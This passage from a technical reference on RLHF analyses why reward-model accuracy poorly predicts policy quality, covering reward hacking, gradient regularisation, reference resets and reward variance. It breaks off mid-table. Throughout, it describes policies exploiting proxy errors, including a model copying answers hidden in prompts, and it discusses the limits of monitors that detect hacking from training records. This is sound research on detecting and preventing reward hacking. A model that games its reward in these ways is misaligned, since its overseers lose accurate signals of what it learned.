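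A cautious threshold may hurt Qwen's win rate just as much when the proxy is better, though the drop looks smaller in percentage points. With five pairs per prompt, a threshold of 0.5 lowered the win rate from 94.5% to 90.4%. This is a drop of 0.60 on the logit scale, compared with 0.56 for the 13-point drop with one pair. However, the two five-pair win rates come from single runs and are only about two standard errors apart.

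Slow learning is a less convincing explanation for Pythia with 20 pairs. A threshold of 0.1 should leave about 90% of the push in place, but the win rate had already fallen from 64.1% to 53.3%. The sweep gives only final win rates, so the certified policies may have improved and then declined. That would be reward hacking, which calls for more caution.

### Every policy's accuracy comes from different pairs

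Within a row, the proxy is trained the same way but the policies' responses differ. Changing the amount of data changes both, which makes the accuracies even harder to compare.

Pairs with close true scores are harder to rank, because a reward model is sure to order a pair correctly only when its error in the score difference is smaller than the true difference. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) use this fact in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* To test the effect of these margins, they trained small networks on synthetic comparisons between 16 items. When they spaced the true scores evenly but kept the items' order, the networks learned the order more accurately, especially from few comparisons. The gain was largest for pairs whose original scores were close.

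We can estimate how much this could affect on-policy accuracy. Suppose the gold scores of a policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and the proxy adds an independent normal error with standard deviation $e$ to each. Its accuracy is

$$A = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{s}{e}$$

This gives 75% when $s = e$, 65% when $s = e/2$ and 58% when $s = e/4$. So if a proxy's errors stay the same size, its accuracy falls by 10 points when the spread in quality drops from $e$ to $e/2$. If the spread halves and accuracy does not change, the proxy's errors must have halved too.

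This may be why accuracy barely moved when unmodified Qwen training used five times as much data. A better proxy could have trained a policy whose responses were more uniformly good, making them harder to compare and hiding the proxy's improvement. The same effect could partly explain the higher accuracy of certified policies, if their responses remain more varied and so are easier to compare.

Two studies give indirect evidence that policies narrow in this way. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made sampled answers less diverse, even on questions the policy had not yet solved. *RAGEN-2* (2026) studied language models trained as agents and found that the variation in reward among responses to the same prompt collapsed late in training. Neither study looked at summarisation, and the sweep does not report the spread of gold scores, so narrowing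 remains an inference here. Measuring the variety of the text would not show whether the policy had narrowed, because *RAGEN-2* found only a weak relation between reward variance and the entropy of the output (a rank correlation of −0.14).

Another possible explanation for the jump in Qwen's win rate is the KL penalty. Ono and colleagues retuned it for each amount of data, and a better proxy may have allowed a weaker penalty and let the policy move further from the reference model.

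### Some ranking errors matter more than others

Accuracy counts every misranked pair equally, but the covariance identity shows that the size of the score differences also matters. The location of the errors matters too. *Chasing the Tail* analyses proxies that reverse the order of responses within part of the quality range. A proxy that reverses the order of the better half still ranks 75% of random pairs from the starting policy correctly, but strong optimisation against it leads to a response of median quality, which beats the starting policy's responses only half the time. A proxy that reverses the order of the worst 90% and ranks the top tenth correctly has an accuracy of 19% on random pairs, but its win rate under strong optimisation approaches 100%.

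On-policy accuracy would eventually differ between these two proxies, because the first policy ends up producing responses that its proxy misranks, while the second ends up producing responses that its proxy ranks correctly. Averaging accuracy over the whole run could still obscure the difference.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows that some errors in the proxy reward are harmless or even helpful. If the proxy scores a response below the policy's average, the update generally makes that response less likely, so an error in its score matters little unless the response is one of the best.

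An error in the proxy reward can help when the policy starts out much more likely to give a mediocre response than the best one. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all the others had −1. When trained on the true rewards, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre response and stalled there. When the proxy wrongly gave that response −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

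A reward that ranks responses perfectly can also train a poor model. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write responses that met two constraints, such as starting with a verb. In one version, a response earned half a point for each constraint it met. This reward always ranks a fully correct response above an incorrect one, so it makes no errors on pairs that the true reward distinguishes. But when one constraint was much easier than the other at the start of training, the model sometimes learned only the easier one. It could learn both when only fully correct responses were rewarded.

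They also designed an accuracy measure that ignores a misranked pair if the worse response scores below the policy's average. They tested it by training four language models against 13 reward models, with another reward model as gold. It usually predicted the gain in gold score better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so ignoring harmless errors did not make accuracy a reliable guide. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) examines why training can also be slow with an accurate reward model if its scores barely differ between responses.

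A few large errors could explain why Pythia with 20 pairs combined 69.2% accuracy with a win rate of only 43.0%. The sweep records how often the proxy misranked a pair but not by how much, so it can't confirm this.

### Did the proxy overfit?

Ono and colleagues suggest that proxies trained on more than a million pairs overfit. The certified Pythia runs offer some support. At a threshold of 0.4, the win rate fell from 77.9% with 10 pairs per prompt to 43.0% with 20.

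The rest of the sweep fits an overfitting explanation less well. For unmodified Pythia training, the win rate rose from 55.3% with 10 pairs to 64.1% with 20, and Qwen's showed no general decline. Pythia's on-policy accuracy was also higher with 20 pairs than with 10 in all seven settings, so if the proxy overfitted, it did not misrank the policies' responses more often.

The proxy reward model may instead have become too confident. Larger score gaps on the pairs it still misranked would raise its Bradley-Terry loss and push the policy further in the wrong direction without changing its accuracy. The loss on new pairs would show whether this happened, but the sweep reports only accuracy.

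### Measurements that would separate the causes

Researchers could test several of these explanations with scores they already collect, since both models score the policy's responses every 50 steps. For example, they could report accuracy separately for pairs with small gold-score differences (close pairs) and large ones (clear pairs). Suppose a proxy ranks 55% of close pairs and 75% of clear pairs correctly. Its overall accuracy is 65% if half the pairs are clear but 60% if only a quarter are, even though its accuracy on each kind is the same in both cases. If the proxy is more accurate on certified policies' responses even when comparing pairs with similar gold-score differences, then those policies are producing responses that the proxy judges more accurately.

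This has a precedent in work on preference data. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) grouped comparisons by the average score difference across ten reward models and found that the original labels agreed with GPT-4's more often when the difference was larger.

To compare proxies trained on different amounts of data, researchers could have every proxy rank the same pairs of responses, drawn from the starting policy and several trained policies. If the Qwen proxy trained on five pairs per prompt did much better than the one trained on one pair per prompt, harder on-policy comparisons must have hidden its improvement. Using the same pairs would not help to compare thresholds, because runs that share a proxy would all get the same accuracy.

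To look for large errors, researchers could report the covariance of proxy and gold scores for each prompt alongside accuracy.

The best test of slow learning is to train for longer. If the Qwen run at a threshold of 0.5 reached a win rate of 66.9% with more steps or a weaker KL penalty, slow learning would be the likely cause of its low score. The penalty can only be weakened so far, because the gold score of Pythia 1B collapsed at a coefficient of 0.001 even with certification. For Pythia with 20 pairs per prompt, the 21-point fall comes from just two runs, so the first step should be to repeat them with more seeds and plot the win rate throughout training.

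## Gradient regularisation: reward-model error falls after the reward levels off

A proxy's Bradley-Terry loss depends on the size of its errors as well as their number, unlike the accuracy figures in the threshold sweep. In February 2026, Ackermann and colleagues, now including Michael Noukhovitch, published training runs in which they measured this loss on the current policy's responses. They argue that the proxy is more accurate in regions where small changes to the policy barely affect the proxy reward. Gradient regularisation is a penalty that steers training towards those regions.

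### How loss and accuracy can disagree

Suppose proxy P ranks 70% of pairs correctly and always scores the two responses 1 point apart, while proxy Q ranks 80% correctly and always scores them 4 points apart.

| Proxy | Accuracy | Loss on a correctly ranked pair | Loss on a misranked pair | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.61 |
| Q | 80% | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.82 |
| Q, with all scores divided by 3 | 80% | 0.23 | 1.57 | 0.50 |

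Q is more accurate than P but has a higher loss, above the 0.69 that a proxy would get by giving every response the same score. Dividing Q's scores by 3 lowers its loss to 0.50 without changing any ranking. A falling loss can therefore mean fewer errors, smaller errors or just a better scale.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compares an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model with one trained on graded preferences. The graded model misranked 35% fewer test pairs (282 versus 433), and its average score gap on misranked pairs was 87% smaller (0.50 versus 3.83). Accuracy measures only the first improvement, though part of the second could come from the graded model's scores being on a smaller scale overall.

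### From a small gradient norm to a lower loss

The policy gradient is a vector with one entry for each policy parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the mean proxy reward changes as that parameter changes. The gradient norm is the length of this vector, and it equals the fastest rate at which a small change to the parameters can raise or lower the reward.

Ackermann and colleagues would ideally maximise the proxy reward minus a multiple of the proxy's loss on the policy's own responses. But measuring that loss requires new labels throughout training, so they penalise the squared gradient norm instead. If $\phi$ stands for the policy's parameters and $J(\phi)$ for its mean proxy reward, the objective is

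$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. They justify the substitution in three steps.

The penalty favours flat optima, where the reward changes little if the parameters move. The gradient is zero at every peak, so the penalty acts only on the slopes. If the reward falls by $ax^2/2$ at a distance $x$ from a peak, the penalised objective falls by $(a/2 + \gamma a^2)\,x^2$. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the penalty makes this fall 10% larger around a flat peak with $a = 1$, but twice as large around a sharp one with $a = 10$. Because training steps are noisy, the parameters are rarely exactly at a peak, so the penalty makes training less likely to settle around sharp peaks.

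A flat optimum also makes sharp reward differences between similar responses unlikely. Ackermann and colleagues treat a response as a point in space, which the policy produces by adding normally distributed noise $Z$ to a mean response. Changing the policy's parameters moves the mean, so if small moves barely lower the proxy reward, the reward cannot be steep near the mean.

Call a pair sharp if its responses lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other but their proxy scores differ by more than $K$. Let $G$ be an upper limit on the slope of the proxy reward at the mean response, and $b$ a limit on how quickly that slope changes. Then

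$$P(\text{sharp pair}) \;\le\; 2\,P(\|Z\| > \rho), \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{b}\left(\frac{K}{\delta} - G\right)$$

because no sharp pair can occur within a distance $\rho$ of the mean. For example, take $\delta = 1$, $K = 3$, $b = 2$ and one-dimensional noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A slope limit of 1 guarantees that at most 9% of pairs are sharp, while a limit of 2 allows up to 63%.

The last step is that sharp pairs imply excess loss if the true reward is smooth. Suppose the true rewards of two responses within a distance $\delta$ differ by at most $L\delta$, and that this is less than $K$. The proxy's loss then exceeds the loss of the true reward function by at least

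$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\,P(\text{sharp pair})$$

With $L = 0.5$ and the numbers above, annotators would choose the better response in a sharp pair at most 62% of the time, but the proxy implies a probability of at least 95%. The bound is then 0.22 times the share of sharp pairs, or about 0.02 if that share is 9%. The bound is loose because an exact calculation gives an excess of at least 0.52 for each of these pairs.

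A sharp pair can still be ranked correctly. If the better response leads by 0.5 in true reward and by 3 in proxy reward, the proxy is overconfident but ranks the pair correctly, so accuracy does not change. This overconfidence raises the loss only if the worse response is sometimes labelled the winner. If the gold model always labels its higher-scoring response the winner, as in the 2025 experiments on off-policy correction, a correctly ranked pair with a large gap has an especially low loss.

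The argument also covers only one source of error. A flat optimum limits the number of sharp pairs, but the proxy can still be wrong in a smooth way, for example by giving slightly more reward for every extra sentence.

It is also unclear how well the argument applies to text. The second step requires responses that can change by arbitrarily small amounts, but there is no summary halfway between two others. The second and third steps both require a distance between responses. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring it in the language model's internal representations, so that responses with similar meanings are close together. Even then, one wrong digit could make an otherwise similar answer worthless, so the true reward would not be smooth.

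Images fit these assumptions better because pixel values can change almost continuously. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives a similar explanation of reward hacking in image generators and reduces the hacking by using gradients from a flattened reward model. For language models, the support for gradient regularisation comes mainly from experiments.

### Reference resets on TL;DR

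The first experiments use reference resets, which regularly update the KL reference and were also part of the 2025 off-policy correction. Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia 1B on TL;DR with Dr.GRPO, using a fixed proxy reward model and Skywork-Reward as the gold model. In most runs, they reset the reference every 200 steps.

They tracked the proxy reward, the gradient norm and the proxy's loss on new pairs labelled by the gold model. They also estimated sharpness by making 32 random changes to the policy's parameters and recording the largest drop in mean proxy reward.

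After each reset, the gradient norm spiked and the proxy reward climbed quickly. The gradient norm fell only once the reward had levelled off, and sharpness and the proxy's loss fell with it. The next round therefore started with a lower loss. The proxy never changed, so the policy must have moved to responses where its loss was lower.

These curves show the proxy reward levelling off, but not whether the gold win rate was still rising as the loss fell. The policy's responses may also have become more alike, which would shrink the gaps between their scores. Smaller gaps tend to reduce the gradient norm and would pull a loss above 0.69 down towards that value. Measuring accuracy on the same pairs would help to show whether the proxy was also ranking them better.

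Longer rounds generally gave a higher gold score at the same KL divergence, which supports the idea that training past the point where the reward levels off is useful. Rounds of 400 steps took too much compute to use throughout.

These are the gold win rates on TL;DR:

| Model | Starting policy | DPO | DPO with resets | Dr.GRPO, fixed reference | Dr.GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
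| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets added about 16 points for the smaller model in each family and 8 for Pythia 2.8B, but nothing for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, possibly because there was little hacking to prevent. Ono and colleagues found that this Qwen model's proxy stayed fairly accurate on this task even under unmodified training.

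Resets made little difference to DPO. Ackermann and colleagues suggest this is because DPO has no separate reward model, and so no sharp peaks in reward-model scores for the policy to exploit.

They also compared a run with resets and a KL penalty of 0.3 against a run without resets and a penalty of 0.06. In theory, five rounds with resets lead to the same optimal policy as the run without them. After 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. The gain therefore came from finding better responses among those the proxy scored highly, not from a higher proxy reward.

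Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, explain why resets help even when the reward is correct. They construct a case in which the starting policy gives the best response about one time in six. Standard training on the correct reward first makes that response extremely rare, even as the average reward rises, and then stalls for a very long time. They call this coverage collapse. A KL penalty to the starting policy doesn't prevent it, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy also allows the collapse. With resets, the policy can move far over many rounds even if the penalty is strong in each one.

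Coverage collapse could contribute to the gains on TL;DR, but it would normally produce a difference in proxy reward, so it does not easily explain why two runs with similar proxy rewards had such different gold rewards.

### Explicit regularisation on AlpacaFarm

Resets reduce the gradient norm only indirectly and need many training steps, so Ackermann and colleagues also penalised it directly. They compute the gradient, take a tiny trial step towards lower proxy reward, and compute the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients shows how quickly the slope is changing, which the penalty requires. Both calculations use the same sampled responses, so the penalty adds little time. In one mathematics experiment, a policy update took 0.15 seconds instead of 0.06, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

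They tested this method on AlpacaFarm with GPT-4.1 Nano as the gold model and no KL penalty. They tuned each type of regularisation separately and stopped training early on the basis of the win rate during training. These are the gold win rates for Qwen 2.5 policies:

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
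| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation did best at every size, but only the gain at 3 billion parameters is large. For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, Ackermann and colleagues ran the whole pipeline three times, with a new starting policy and proxy each time. The table above shows the second run.

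| Training, 1.5B policy | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
| KL penalty with resets | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.3% | 29.2% | 40.2% |

Resets outperformed gradient regularisation only in the third run, which had the most accurate proxy. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that gradient regularisation helps most when the proxy is weak. This makes sense if a weak proxy has more sharp peaks to avoid, but three runs are little evidence, and they differed in their starting policies as well as their proxies.

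The direct penalty looks weaker on TL;DR. In single runs with Pythia 1B, the best of four penalty strengths reached 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for a tuned KL penalty and 78.1% for resets. These runs come from a comparison of implementation choices, so they may not show the method's best performance.

In another TL;DR experiment, Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 0.5B with different strengths of gradient regularisation and measured the proxy's loss on 4,096 pairs labelled by the gold model. Stronger regularisation gave a lower loss, and with strong regularisation the loss fell below its starting value. They did not see this with a KL penalty or with resets.

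The policy had therefore moved to responses on which the proxy had a lower loss than on responses like those in its training data. This is unlikely to be because the responses became more uniform. The proxy's loss should start below 0.69 because the proxy learned from the starting policy's responses, and shrinking score gaps would push the loss up towards 0.69. However, the policy may have started to produce pairs that differed more clearly in quality. The experiment measured only loss, so we don't know whether the summaries improved too.

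### The gradient norm as a warning sign

Developers can calculate the gradient norm from the training run alone, so it could serve as a warning of reward hacking that needs no gold labels. Ackermann and colleagues saw it rise when hacking began in a mathematics task judged by a language model.

The earlier five-response example shows the same pattern. Response E has the highest proxy score and the lowest gold score, and $t$ measures the strength of optimisation. For the gradient norms below, we assume that each response has its own adjustable parameter.

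| $t$ | Probability of E | Gold win rate | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 49.5% | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 6% | 58.5% | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 53.4% | 1.53 |
| 1 | 91% | 7.7% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 99.98% | 0.0% | 0.001 |

The norm more than doubles as the policy discovers E, but it falls almost to zero once nearly all of the policy's responses are E. Norms of 0.64 and 0.62 occur at win rates of 58.5% and 7.7%, so a single reading is very weak evidence of the win rate. The spike is also ambiguous, because the gradient norms would be exactly the same if E had the highest gold score instead of the lowest. The spike would then mark the discovery of the best response.

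In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a general version of this for automatic checkers that accept or reject answers. They compare a case where every accepted answer is correct with one where some are wrong. If the checker and training method are the same, the complete training record, including gradients, has the same distribution in both cases, so no monitor that uses only this record can tell them apart. The same reasoning applies to a learned proxy, because gold scores play no part in the policy updates. The gradient norm can therefore indicate hacking only with an added assumption, such as a smooth true reward.

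Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularisation may favour optima of the proxy reward that are flat but wrong. The regularisation could then cause reward hacking, and a low gradient norm would be misleading. They did not observe this in their experiments.

A later test by another team may be an example. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with the correct answer hidden in the prompt, so the model could earn the reward by copying it. All the runs had a weak KL penalty. The team measured true reward on problems without this loophole.

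| Training | Peak true reward | After one pass over the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Updates restricted to trusted directions | 0.522–0.541 | 0.516–0.532 | 0.510–0.529 |

Gradient regularisation delayed the hacking but did not prevent it. Copying the answer probably keeps earning the reward after small changes to the policy, which would make it a flat but wrong optimum. Deng and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a stronger penalty might have worked better. Their own method, in the last row, restricts updates to directions learned from brief training on clean data, so it uses information about the intended task that gradient regularisation does not use.

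Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) first posted their paper as *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The conference version replaces "Prevents" with "Mitigates", which fits Deng's results better.

The direction of a gradient may distinguish hacking responses from honest ones better than its norm does. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate gradient for each response, using the ordinary language-modelling loss, not the policy gradient. Early in training on logic problems, the average norm was 0.33 for hacking responses (standard deviation 0.45) and 0.25 for honest ones (standard deviation 0.13). On mathematics problems, the averages were 0.23 and 0.24.

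When Wang and colleagues discarded the lengths and grouped responses by gradient direction, they detected hacking on the logic problems with an F1 score of about 80%. This score combines the share of hacks found with the share of flagged responses that were hacks. The gradients alone did not show which group contained the hacks, so they used a strong language model to inspect 16 responses from each group and decide.

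## Reward variance: an accurate reward model that teaches slowly

Gradient regularisation steers a policy towards regions where the proxy reward is flat. But if the reward is already flat around the starting policy, training has almost no gradient to use. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, March 2025) showed that this can happen even when the proxy ranks every pair of responses correctly. Gold quality then stagnates even though the policy is not exploiting any error in the proxy.

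### Margins and reward variance

Reward variance is the variance of the proxy's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of two responses drawn independently from the policy, then

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(r) = \mathbb{E}\,\big(r - \mathbb{E}\,r\big)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,(r_1 - r_2)^2$$

The second equality holds because multiplying out the square gives $2\,\mathbb{E}\,r^2 - 2\,(\mathbb{E}\,r)^2$, which is twice the variance. Reward variance therefore depends on the gap between the proxy's scores for two typical responses, while accuracy depends only on which response the proxy scores higher.

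Suppose a policy gives a poor, a fair and a good response equally often, with gold scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and only the good one beats the reference. Two proxies rank the three responses correctly but with very different margins. The table uses the exact solution of the penalised objective from the start of this reference, where $t$ is one divided by the strength of the KL penalty.

| Proxy | Scores | Reward variance at start | Gold win rate, $t=0$ | $t=1$ | $t=5$ |
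|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.167 | 33.3% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| Narrow | 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.00007 | 33.3% | 33.7% | 35.0% |

On-policy accuracy is 100% in every cell. With the narrow proxy, even a perfect optimiser would barely move the policy, because the KL penalty outweighs the tiny differences in reward. Without a penalty, gradient training would eventually reach the same policies with either proxy, but it would take exactly 50 times as long with the narrow one because the gradient is 50 times smaller.

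### A minimum training time

Razin, Wang and colleagues prove a lower limit on training time that holds for any language model that chooses tokens through the usual softmax function. They assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that training follows the exact gradient in very small steps. The time $t_\gamma$ that a prompt's expected gold score needs to rise by $\gamma$ then satisfies

$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; C\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(r)\Big)^{-1/3}$$

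The average is over the training prompts. The factor $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters. Cutting the average variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. The same limit applies to the expected proxy score.

The proof starts from the policy gradient, which averages each response's advantage times the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely. When the scores are nearly equal, every advantage is close to zero, and so is the gradient. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that the size of the gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of the reward variance.

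A small initial gradient makes training slow only if the gradient cannot grow quickly. The 2025 proof establishes this by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective are also small. The parameters therefore move at a speed of at most about $\mathrm{Var}^{1/3}$, and covering the distance needed for a fixed gain takes at least about $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$ time.

The actual slowdown can be larger than the theorem's minimum. In the three-response example, the variances differ by a factor of 2,500. This raises the theorem's minimum training time about 14-fold, but the actual training times differ 50-fold. For policies with a separate parameter for each response, as in this example, the proof gives a stronger exponent of −1/2, which matches the factor of 50. The theorem gives only a lower bound on training time, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

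Razin, Zhou and colleagues found that a higher learning rate was not enough to fix the slow learning caused by low reward variance. Adam, the standard optimiser, already rescales the gradient, but it does so for the whole batch, so prompts with low reward variance still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. In three of the seven text-generation datasets they examined, many prompts had near-zero reward variance even though the model's responses to them scored poorly. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning helped most. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on 1% of the prompts reached 96% of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

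### An inaccurate proxy can be faster

The second theorem compares a perfectly accurate proxy with one that misranks almost every pair. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses. The accurate proxy ranks them all correctly, but its scores fall within a tiny range. The inaccurate one gives a score of 1 to a single good response and scores near zero to the other 999, which it ranks in reverse order. It correctly ranks only the 999 pairs that include the good response, out of 499,500, so its accuracy is 0.2%.

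Training with the inaccurate proxy still leads the policy to give the good response, in a time at most proportional to $1/\pi_0(y)$, where $\pi_0(y)$ is that response's starting probability. Training with the accurate proxy can take arbitrarily longer, because its margins can be narrow with no lower limit.

This example counts all pairs equally, but the general theorem allows any way of sampling them, including from the starting policy, and almost any two accuracies. High on-policy accuracy at the start of training therefore does not rule out slow learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues still consider accuracy desirable, because more accurate proxies are usually harder to hack. The theorem describes the early part of training, when a policy trained on a less accurate proxy can improve faster. It does not apply to best-of-n, where a perfectly accurate proxy is always optimal because only the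 order of the scores matters.

### Separating accuracy from variance in an experiment

To test the theory, Razin, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on AlpacaFarm and then trained it on 8,284 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They used RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt, and ran each setting three times. They measured the increase in mean score from the gold model, ArmoRM, not the win rate.

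To vary accuracy and variance, they trained five proxies on the same number of gold-labelled pairs but changed the share of prompts whose pairs were sampled from the starting policy, from 0% to 100%. The other prompts came with UltraFeedback's own responses. A sixth reward model used the gold scores but multiplied them by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, which preserves every ranking within a prompt. They rescaled the scores of all six models to have the same overall spread, then evaluated each model on 500 prompts. Fixed-set accuracy is accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses.

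| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy at start | Fixed-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The shrunken gold model raised the gold score much more slowly than most of the inaccurate proxies. Only one ranking of the gold-score gains after the first epoch is consistent with the published rank correlations. The proxy with 50% on-policy pairs had the largest gain, followed by the proxies with 75%, 100% and 25%, then the shrunken gold model, and finally the proxy with no on-policy pairs. Of the five trained proxies, the one with no on-policy pairs had the highest fixed-set accuracy and the lowest on-policy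 accuracy. According to Razin, Wang and colleagues, proxies with this combination taught poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

Reward variance was an excellent guide to the increase in proxy reward after one epoch, with a correlation of 0.98. It was a less reliable guide to the gold score, especially in four further experiments with Pythia 1B. These are the correlations with the increase in gold score:

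| Experiment | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Fixed-set accuracy | Variance and accuracy averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia 1B, rewards rescaled differently | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Pythia 1B, different gold model | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |

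The last column averages reward variance with accuracy on both kinds of pairs. It beats variance alone in every row, which makes sense because variance limits how fast the proxy reward can rise, while accuracy affects how much of that rise carries over to the gold score. In the last row the proxies had similar variances, so variance could explain little of the difference between them.

Each correlation is computed from only six reward models, so a value below about 0.81 is not significant at the 5% level. The shrunken gold model also has a large influence on the correlations. Among the five trained proxies in the main experiment, on-policy accuracy and reward variance fall together, so without the gold model both would rank the increases in proxy reward equally well. The experiment shows convincingly that an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly if someone shrinks its margins on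 purpose, but it is weaker evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a model.

### Why a proxy can beat the gold model at first

In the first two epochs or so, some proxies raised the gold score faster than training on the gold scores themselves did. The reward variances in the table of reward models suggest why. All the scores have an overall variance of about 1, so the gold scores' reward variance of 0.256 means that only about a quarter of their variation is between responses to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts, and the policy can't learn from it. For the proxy trained only on on-policy pairs, 63% of the variation is between responses to the same prompt.

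The advantage was temporary: with longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the proxies than under the gold model, and in some runs it fell as the policy began to hack the proxy. The best reward model after one epoch can therefore differ from the best after six. More accurate reward models also usually reached a given gold score at a lower KL divergence.

### Telling slow learning from reward hacking

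A flat gold win rate could mean either slow learning or reward hacking. The proxy reward is the quickest way to tell them apart, because it keeps rising during hacking but stays nearly flat during slow learning. In the three-response example, the narrow proxy's mean score rises only from 0.5000 to 0.5003 by $t = 5$.

On-policy accuracy helps distinguish slow learning from hacking. It usually falls during hacking, as it did towards 50% in Ono and colleagues' Pythia 1B run, but during slow learning it stays near its starting value because the policy's responses have hardly changed. The KL divergence stays small for the same reason, which also distinguishes slow learning from a run that has finished learning, where both scores are flat but the policy has already changed a lot.

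Reward hacking and slow learning need opposite remedies. A stronger KL penalty or earlier stopping can limit hacking but would slow learning further. A policy that is learning slowly from an accurate proxy needs more training, a weaker KL penalty or wider reward margins.

Averages across prompts can hide a mix of reward hacking and slow learning. With the shrunken gold model, half of the prompts had almost no reward variance and the other half had their normal margins. With an imperfect proxy, a policy could similarly hack the prompts with wide margins while barely changing on the rest. Reporting reward variance and the change in gold score for each prompt would show this.

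Variance at the start of training can also be misleading. Shang and colleagues simulated a policy that stalled on a mediocre response, and they point out that the reward function that caused the stall had the higher variance at first. Suppose a policy gives the best response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 92% and bad ones 7%, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The true reward has a variance of 0.21, while a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 has a variance of 0.04.

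Once training on the true rewards has led the policy to give the mediocre response 99.9% of the time and the best one otherwise, the reward variance is only 0.00004. The proxy reward in such a run rises and then stalls, which looks like successful convergence. Developers therefore need to track reward variance throughout training, but a low value is a problem only if better responses exist.

### The same reward model with different policies

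Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose a reward model scores one excellent response 1 and every other response −1. A policy that produces the excellent response half the time has a reward variance of 1, while a policy that produces it once in a thousand times has a variance of 0.004. A third theorem uses this dependence to construct two reward models and two groups of policies such that each reward model teaches one group quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly. All the policies start with the same expected gold score, so initial quality does not explain the difference in speed.

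Razin, Wang and colleagues tested this with four public reward models and six starting policies, again with ArmoRM as the gold model. The table gives the increase in gold score after two epochs, averaged over three runs. "SFT" marks policies they fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, and "Instruct" marks the developer's instruction-tuned versions.

| Starting policy | GRM-Gemma 2B | GRM-Llama 3B | RM-Tulu 8B | RM-Gemma 2B |
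|---|---|---|---|---|
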